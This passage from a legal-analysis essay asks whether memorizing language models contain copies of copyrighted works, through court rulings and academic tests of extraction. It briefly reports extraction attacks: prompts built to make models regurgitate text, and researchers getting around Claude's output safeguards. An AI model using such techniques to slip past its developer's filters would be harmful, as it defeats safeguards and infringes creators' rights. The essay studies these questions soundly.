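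Wyczik also thinks OpenAI has a good argument on appeal. A European directive lets member states excuse the incidental inclusion of a work in "other material". The Munich judges required the other material to be a work itself, which a training set is not, but Wyczik notes that the directive contains no such requirement. If he is right, a court could agree that the model contains copies and still excuse them.

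The judgment is under appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The lower court declined to refer the case to the European Union's Court of Justice because it saw no doubt about how to interpret EU law. The EU court may give guidance anyway. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, one of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable for responses from its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and liability for a chatbot's responses doesn't settle whether the model is a copy.

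### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London issued a decision that appears to go the other way. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Stability had trained the model outside the United Kingdom, so during the trial Getty dropped its claim about training. It also dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs. Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "article" that is an "infringing copy" of a work.

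Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, whether or not the model contained its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article could be something intangible, such as a model that people use over the internet, but she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. According to Wyczik, she found that Stable Diffusion did not "store or reproduce" Getty's images and that its parameters had never contained an infringing copy.

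The two courts therefore answered different questions on different evidence. The Munich judges had chatbot transcripts containing the lyrics. Haviv and colleagues report that Getty got Stable Diffusion to produce its trademark by imitating the exact wording and structure of its captions, but that doesn't show the model can reproduce a Getty photograph. A judge could consistently accept both rulings by holding that a model is a copy of works it demonstrably reproduces but not of works it merely learned from.

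The London ruling is weak authority for the claim that image models never contain copies. Nobody in that case had to test the claim on particular photographs, and researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. Getty appealed, and the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026, so the High Court's ruling may not be final.

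American courts haven't decided whether a memorized work stored in a model is a copy. They have mostly rejected the cruder claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. *The rare bug is an existential threat* quotes the judge in the case against Meta, who said this would mean setting the Llama model beside Sarah Silverman's book and finding them similar. He said that trying to understand that "makes my head explode". The comparison would be less strange if someone first extracted the book from Llama. The US Copyright Office has said that parameters can contain fixed copies, although Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case for this.

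### Four academic positions

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of the works it has memorized, and only of those. By their definition, a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work. Since the prompt didn't contain that portion, it must already have been in the parameters, and how it is encoded there doesn't matter legally.

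Cooper and Lemley agree that memorized works are in the parameters, but they doubt that judges will treat every one as a copy. Copyright law developed around objects that give the same result every time, while a model may produce a passage on some attempts and not on others. They therefore predict that American courts will apply a functional test of how easy the work is to extract. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Lemley was unsure whether a model contains a book or "a set of instructions" for making one on request. The difference could be expensive for AI companies, because courts can order the destruction of infringing copies.

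They are predicting what judges will do, and they call the result unsatisfying as policy. So Cooper's two papers don't contradict each other, although they could lead to opposite verdicts on the same model.

Haviv and colleagues accept that models encode information about their training data, but deny that extracting a work proves the model contains a copy. They say courts have cared whether people can retrieve a work. An encrypted PDF whose key no one holds contains all the information in the original, but it arguably isn't a copy. A disk arguably doesn't hold a copy of a deleted file either, even if a specialist could recover the file. They add that researchers can use brain scans to reconstruct pictures people have seen, and that this doesn't show that a brain contains a copy of the picture.

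The last comparison supports not treating Harrison's memory as a copy, but it fits language models badly. Software that reconstructs images from brain scans has learned from many photographs and fills in what the scan leaves out. The program that picks tokens from a language model contains nothing from *Harry Potter*, so the words have to come from the parameters or the prompt. The objection that the extraction method supplies the text is stronger when researchers provide half the passage, as they did with *The Great Gatsby*.

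Haviv and colleagues also stress the user's role, citing an American appeal ruling that owning a machine others use to make illegal copies isn't enough for direct liability. That reasoning fits a photocopier, which contains no work until a customer supplies one, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that recites "Männer" when asked for it by name.

Edward Lee is a law professor at Santa Clara University who wrote *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025). In *How courts should treat AI models' memorization of some content* (2025), published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he argues that plaintiffs should have to prove that the model memorized their particular work by showing an infringing output. He says it isn't enough that models in general memorize some of their training data. He compares this to a 1969 case in which an American court wouldn't let a plaintiff rely on probability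 to show that the defendant had sold a certain tire.

Lee's rule doesn't change the definition of a copy, so someone could agree with Cooper and Grimmelmann about what a model contains and with Lee about how to prove it. American judges already have a similar requirement for claims about outputs. According to *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* (Whitford, 2026), copyright owners must plausibly allege that the output is substantially similar to their work.

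His comparison with the tire is right for general statistics, such as a finding that models memorize 1% of their training data, but not for measurements of a single work. If a model assigns a page of a novel a vastly higher probability than comparable pages that weren't in its training data, that is specific evidence about that novel, even if no one has gotten the model to output the page.

### Three test cases

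Three examples make these positions easier to compare. In the first, a short prompt produces the work on the first attempt, as "Mr. and Mrs. D" did with *Harry Potter*. In the second, a passage appears about once in a thousand attempts. In the third, the model produces the passage only after further training on other books. The authors give some of the answers below directly, and the rest follow from their premises.

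| | First attempt | One attempt in 1,000 | Only after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich judges | Copy | Copy | Probably a copy |
| Cooper and Grimmelmann | Copy | Copy | Probably a copy |
| Lemley and Cooper | Copy | Probably not | Probably not |
| Haviv and colleagues | Disputed | Not shown | Not shown |
| Edward Lee | Proved | Proved, if the plaintiff has the output | Not proved for the original model |

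Most of the positions agree that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*. Haviv and colleagues might still object, but their own test is whether people can retrieve the work. Given the same short prompt and settings, the model produces the same near-exact book every time, which is much like opening a PDF. When Lemley and Cooper tried the same procedure with the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*, the model named the hero, whom the prompt hadn't mentioned, but wrote a different story. On that evidence, the model contains some information about *Sandman Slim* but not a copy of it.

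Opinions differ on whether a model contains a copy of a passage that it outputs once in a thousand attempts. Someone would need 693 attempts for an even chance of seeing the passage and 2,995 for a 95% chance, and would have to recognize it among the failures, so a user arguably can't extract it straightforwardly. But GEMA pointed out in its case against OpenAI that the randomness comes from the software that picks the tokens. The parameters assign the passage the same probability every time.

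Under the functional test, identical parameters could be a copy for someone who can run beam search but not for a chatbot's customers. That is a defect in the test, because copyright law normally treats two identical files alike. If any chance of extraction is enough instead, a model is a copy of passages that no user will ever receive, and every company that downloads it infringes without being able to find out which works it has infringed.

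Further training is the hardest case because it changes the parameters. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the extra training used other novels, so it can't have taught DeepSeek the 400 words of Joan Didion's essay. The wording was very probably in the original model. The Munich judges' remark about special knowledge suggests they would call that model a copy. Haviv and colleagues would compare the model to the deleted file.

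Both answers are defensible, but neither settles how a court should treat the person who did the extra training. If the original model wasn't a copy and the new one is, that person made the copy, perhaps without having seen Didion's essay. That would be odd, since it was the developer who trained on her book. The comparison to a deleted file also gets weaker as recovery gets easier. A model released today could count as a copy next year because someone had published a better way to recover text from it, even though its parameters hadn't changed.

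### What each position would have to measure

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, the natural evidence is a comparison of the probabilities the model assigns to the work and to unseen works, which serve as negative controls. It would include how much of the work passes this test. The definition also requires that reconstruction be possible, and a court that adopted it would have to decide whether that includes passages the model is very unlikely to produce. For Llama 3.1 70B, more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* consists of such passages. The model seems to have memorized them, but nobody could expect to extract them word for word in a realistic number of attempts.

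Lemley and Cooper's test requires the extraction probability under stated conditions, including the prompt, the number of attempts, the cost and the method of choosing tokens. It also requires a cutoff, but they don't give a numerical one. Raising the cutoff from a 1% to a 50% chance of extraction would more than halve the share of *Harry Potter* that counts as copied in Llama 3.1 70B.

Haviv and colleagues would measure a model's outputs instead of the model itself. They would count how often ordinary prompts produce protected expression, after allowing for what the prompt itself revealed. Researchers could estimate the prompt's contribution by giving the same prompts to a model that was not trained on the work. Extraction studies rarely measure this kind of regurgitation, and Lemley and Cooper describe its frequency as poorly understood.

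Edward Lee's rule requires the least measurement. The plaintiff must produce one output, show that it came from the defendant's model, and persuade a court that it is too similar to the work. But the rule could protect a developer whose filter blocks the output while the parameters still hold the text. The plaintiff would then need a court order to test the model without the filter.

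## Should models be judged by the rule for human authors?

No court cared whether George Harrison's memory held a copy of "He's So Fine" until he released a song that reproduced it. Many defenders of AI training want the same treatment for models, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may learn from everything they read or hear, and they owe nobody a fee for using what they learned.
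2. Copyright law holds them liable only if they produce something that takes protected expression from an earlier work.
3. At that point it doesn't matter whether they meant to copy.
4. Training a model is like reading in the ways that matter.
5. So the law should leave training alone and judge models only by their outputs.

The first premise is true if the reader got the book lawfully. The second is a little too strong. Someone who types out a whole novel for private use has still made a copy, and may need an exception such as fair use. Remembering the novel needs no exception because the law doesn't treat a memory as a copy.

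AI companies probably like the third premise least, because even if the argument succeeds, they end up with the rule under which Harrison lost. OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug", but under this rule that is no more of an excuse than Harrison's sincerity was. Developers would also get little help from the defence of independent creation, because their training data includes nearly every famous work.

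Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise.

### Training makes copies

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California over the use of their books to train Anthropic's model, Claude. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic copied each book from a central library into a training set, made a cleaned version without page numbers, converted that into tokens, and copied the tokens repeatedly during training. Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate the number of copies, whereas a person who reads a novel makes none.

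The usual reply is that courts often excuse copies that nobody reads. The Ninth Circuit let video game companies copy a console maker's code to work out how to make compatible games, and the Second Circuit let Google scan whole books for its search tool. This is a decent reply, but it relies on fair use rather than on the comparison with reading. A reader doesn't need an excuse, whereas a developer has to win on fair use, which depends partly on the effect on the market for the original. The comparison therefore doesn't show that courts should ignore training.

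Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. His *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) explains why he thought the earlier cases fit language models badly. The game companies wanted only the functional parts of the code, and Google's search would work just as well on books full of gibberish. He reasoned that a language model, by contrast, needs good prose because it learns from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how people express ideas.

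But people learn from other writers' expression too, so this can't be what separates them from models. Judge Alsup asked whether someone would violate copyright by reading the modern classics for their exceptional prose, memorizing them and then writing in a blend of their styles, and answered "Of course not."

### Fidelity and scale

Claude 3.7 Sonnet recited nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel, which almost no human reader could do. Still, some actors and religious reciters memorize very long texts, and copyright law doesn't restrict this until they perform the texts or write them down. Better recall makes infringing output more likely, but a rule about outputs would apply to it when it appears.

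Scale is a more serious problem. Suppose a model reproduces a protected passage once in a million answers, a far lower rate than people showed in the cryptomnesia experiments. If it gives 100 million answers a day, it still makes 100 copies a day.

Each of those copies could infringe, so the rule for human authors still works in principle, but in practice nobody would notice most of them. Bright Tunes could hear "My Sweet Lord" on the radio, but a publisher can't see what a chatbot writes in a private conversation. Judging models by their outputs therefore requires a way to find those outputs, such as usage logs or regular audits, which was never necessary for human authors.

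### What a developer can do that Harrison could not

Jaeger's objection to the subconscious copying rule was that composers can't avoid copying they don't know about. Developers can do more to prevent copying, because they can remove duplicates before training, test the finished model on famous lyrics, and filter its answers. Strict liability is therefore easier to justify against a developer than it was against Harrison.

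None of these precautions is complete, since near-copies survive deduplication and filters miss copied plots. But a developer can easily check before release whether a chatbot recites any of a few thousand well-known songs, whereas Harrison could only have played his song to friends and asked whether it sounded familiar.

Courts can also get better evidence about a model than about a songwriter. The judge in Harrison's case had to guess what had happened in Harrison's subconscious. A model can't testify, and a chatbot asked whether it copied something would only generate a plausible answer. But an expert can run the same prompt thousands of times, compare the probabilities the model assigns to the disputed work with those it assigns to works it wasn't trained on and, if the model is small enough, retrain it without that work.

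But the developer holds most of this evidence. According to Alsup, Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing what it had mixed into the training data for its models, then took it back. He held the gaps in the record against the company. If courts apply the rule for human authors to models, they will probably often have to hold such gaps against developers.

### Bartz and Kadrey

In both cases, the authors' side raised the comparison with human learning. The *Bartz* authors argued that training Claude was like teaching a person to read and write, so they should be able to refuse permission. Alsup replied that authors may charge for access to a book, but that it would be unthinkable to charge people each time they read it, remember it or draw on it. He found the training highly transformative, meaning its purpose was very different from that of the books. When the authors warned of an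 explosion of competing works, he said they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup came close to fully accepting the argument that models should be judged by the rule for human authors. He took for granted that the models had memorized the books almost verbatim. He excused this because Anthropic had placed filtering software between the models and the public, and the plaintiffs didn't allege that any infringing output had reached a user. He said it would be a different case if users had received infringing output. He also applied the condition that a reader must obtain books lawfully. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and he ruled that fair use did not excuse the permanent library it built from them.

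The filters were less secure than this suggests. Ahmed and colleagues got around Claude's safeguards within about three months of the ruling, which makes a filter weak evidence about what a determined user could get. Because they tested other authors' books, their result doesn't prove that Alsup was wrong about the books in his case.

Chhabria called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt". He wrote that a person can use a language model to produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual effort, and that copyright exists to preserve people's incentive to create. Agatha Christie's books might keep selling, but cheap machine-written novels could prevent the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

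Chhabria also rejected a version of the comparison from law professors who supported the authors. They argued that training a model on a book serves much the same purpose as a person reading one, which would make the use less transformative. Chhabria answered that training means predicting missing words and adjusting the model, billions or trillions of times. More importantly, he said, Meta had made a tool that anyone could use to create new work, while a teacher helps only individual students.

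A model's enormous reach therefore helps both sides. It made Meta's use more transformative, and it could also have made the harm to authors much worse. Chhabria's reasoning is consistent, because purpose and market harm are separate factors in fair use. But it suggests that the comparison with learning can't settle these cases, since each side can pick the features that favor it.

Meta won because the thirteen authors had offered no evidence that its models were diluting the market for their books. Chhabria said the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general, and thought unlicensed training would probably be illegal in most cases. Dilution will be hard to prove, though. He said the right comparison is with a world where developers build language models without training them on copyrighted books. Nobody has observed that world, so a plaintiff would need something like the retraining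 experiments that researchers use to measure memorization.

### The 50-token ceiling

Unlike Alsup, Chhabria had measurements of the outputs. Meta had trained its Llama models further to stop them from reproducing certain texts. Its expert used prompts designed to make the models regurgitate text and got no more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert reached 50 tokens in 60% of tests with the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, but conceded that the model couldn't reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

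Chhabria concluded that this was too little to matter. He noted that Google's book search was lawful even though users could see up to 16% of a book in scattered snippets. The order sometimes describes the limit as 50 words, but 50 tokens is fewer than 50 words. Fifty tokens is also the standard length for an extraction test, so the limit may partly reflect how the experts set up their tests.

Later research both supports the finding and limits it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost none of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. This is consistent with the experts' tests, because memorized passages may still be very unlikely to appear in outputs, and Meta's extra training may have made them less likely still. The ceiling is evidence only about these authors' books under those tests. It isn't a general limit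 on what Llama can reproduce, because someone has extracted the whole of *Harry Potter* from it.

### Concord v. Anthropic

The court in *Concord v. Anthropic* does have allegedly infringing outputs to consider. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in 2023 over song lyrics. ABKCO had earlier pursued Harrison on appeal, after acquiring the rights to "He's So Fine".

Both sides asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule without a trial. According to *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), a summary on the lawsuit-tracking site PayAuthors, the publishers say that Anthropic trained on the lyrics to all 499 songs in the case. They say Claude then produced the lyrics on request, along with distorted versions and newly written substitutes. They say *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were different because the authors in those cases showed no infringing output. They also argue that Anthropic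 trained Claude to answer requests for lyrics, and that machine-written lyrics are diluting the market for human ones.

Anthropic's answer combines the learning argument with several others. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company says the lyrics arrived in ordinary web text, among billions of other works, and that training on them was transformative. Anthropic also quotes Universal telling investors in March 2026 that it saw no sign of AI materially diluting its royalties. That is a good point against the claim of harm so far, although Universal has reasons to reassure its investors.

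Lee heard the arguments on 21 October 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to the fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that she did not rule that day. She was less friendly at another hearing on 30 October, where she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in the case, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. News coverage up to early December mentions no decision.

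Under the argument from parity, models should be judged by their outputs, but the argument doesn't include a way to sort those outputs. A lyric reproduced exactly is ordinary extraction, and a garbled one may be a near-verbatim copy. A mash-up might contain several short phrases, each below any sensible minimum length for copying, and a new lyric in a familiar style may copy nothing that anyone owns. A ruling that treats these alike would probably be wrong about some of them.

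This case is separate from the publishers' second suit, which seeks $3 billion and also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes the second suit as a claim over sheet music and songbooks. On 4 November 2026 a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. That ruling doesn't decide the case over the 499 songs. BMG, another music company, has sued Anthropic separately.

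### Who does the copying?

Anthropic also argues that when Claude produces a lyric, the person who asked for it made the copy and is therefore the direct infringer. This argument has some precedent. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that cable subscribers who pressed "record" made the resulting copies, even though the company ran the recorders in its own building.

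A chatbot differs from a recorder because it may supply words that the user doesn't have. The answer should therefore depend on what each side contributed:

| What the user does | Who chose the song | Where the words came from | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes in a lyric and asks for a copy | User | Prompt | User |
| Asks for a lyric by title | User | Model | Developer, and arguably the user |
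| Asks for a new song and gets an old one | Nobody | Model | Developer, and the user if they publish it |

The last row is closest to Harrison's case. The user may never have heard the song and can't know that the output copies it. Under the ordinary rule, a user who releases the output still infringes, because intent doesn't matter and copying from a copy is still copying. That seems harsh when only the developer could have tested for the problem. The Munich judges reasoned similarly when they held Suno responsible for music that the prompts hadn't specified.

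Anthropic also says that the publishers' agents wrote many of the prompts in the *Concord* case. An owner who copies its own song doesn't infringe, so those outputs may not count as infringements. They are still evidence of what Claude would have given anyone else who typed the same words.

Even if users make the copies, a company can be liable for knowingly helping them, which lawyers call contributory infringement. The publishers made this claim, and in October 2025 Lee let it go forward. As Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains, they alleged that Anthropic's own guardrails had alerted it to lyrics in Claude's outputs. This gives companies a reason not to monitor their models for copying, since monitoring can produce evidence against them. The rule applied to Harrison doesn't create this incentive, because it ignores whether the copier knew.

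According to PayAuthors, Anthropic says the publishers dropped their secondary liability claims the night before it filed its brief in April 2026. If Lee now agrees that users do the copying, the publishers could lose all their claims over the outputs, and the lyrics would matter mainly as evidence about whether training was fair.

The company's defence of training relies on *Bartz*, where Alsup excused the training partly because no infringing output had reached users, and told authors that they could sue if one did. If users are then responsible for the outputs, the developer answers for neither the training nor the outputs. Harrison couldn't have blamed his copying on the people who wanted a song from him. Developers can reasonably ask to be judged by the rule for human authors, but only if they accept responsibility for what their models write.

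### Judging the training choices

In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei and colleagues propose looking instead at how the developer trained the model. They would call training fair if it "does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data". A court would examine decisions such as which datasets the developer chose and which it repeated.

They tried this on Pythia 6.9B, whose training data, The Pile, combines 22 datasets. The Pile's makers repeated some datasets that they considered high in quality, so the model saw Wikipedia up to three times. They had also set aside random documents from each dataset for testing, which makes it possible to compare the two groups much as a drug trial compares treated and untreated patients:

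$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta_1 D_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here *Y*ᵢ is a memorization score for document *i*, and *D*ᵢ is 1 if the document was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't. *α* is the average score without training, *β*₁ is the effect of including the document as often as the makers chose to, and *ε*ᵢ covers everything else. Wei and colleagues used up to 1,000 documents per dataset and four different scores. One score was whether the model could complete ten tokens exactly after seeing the previous 40.

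Repeating a document a few times had little effect on how well Pythia memorized it compared with the differences between datasets. So even if OpenAI gave New York Times articles extra weight, as the Times claims, that wouldn't necessarily have caused its models to memorize them. In the *Hubble* experiment, a handful of copies also wasn't enough to make a model recite a Wikipedia passage.

The random split is a good control, but the regression has limits:

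- It estimates an average, which can hide the one book that somebody is suing over, just as Llama's low average for Books3 hid *1984*.
- It assumes that training on one document doesn't affect another. Wei and colleagues admit that this isn't strictly true. If near-copies of a set-aside document were in the training data, the model may have memorized it anyway, and the comparison would understate the effect.
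- The scores cover all text, including facts and boilerplate that nobody owns.

A second regression estimates how leaving out a whole dataset would have changed the model's predictions. Wei and colleagues counted how many similar snippets, or neighbours, a typical snippet has in The Pile, and related the logarithm of that number to how well the model predicts the text. If ten of a snippet's 100 neighbours come from its own dataset, removing that dataset barely matters, but if 90 do, the predicted change is about 22 times as large. Most datasets were closer to the first case, while court opinions and medical papers depended much more on their own datasets.

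This second result is much weaker. It rests on 22 data points with no random assignment, and the number of neighbours did not correlate well with verbatim memorization, the kind that matters most in a copyright case. Wei and colleagues present it as a guide to which retraining experiments are worth running, which seems about right.

Once a plaintiff had shown unauthorized copying, the developer would have to show that its choices didn't add substantially to memorization. Wei and colleagues want developers to set aside random data in advance to run this kind of test. Their proposal lets judges decide how much memorization is substantial, which they accept would be less predictable than a fixed limit.

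The proposal also doesn't account for whether the extra memorization was necessary. Feldman argued that learning rare cases can require some memorization, so a choice that increases it may also make the model more accurate. A judge would need to know whether another method would have worked nearly as well with less copying, and the regression can't show that.

This test differs greatly from the rule for human authors. In Harrison's case, no judge asked whether he should have limited his exposure to other songs. But training a model makes copies, unlike listening to music, so it is reasonable to ask how carefully the developer made them. That question belongs in the fair use analysis of training. A company that carefully deduplicated its data but still released a chatbot that reproduces a hit song would have a good defence of the training, but would still be responsible for the output.
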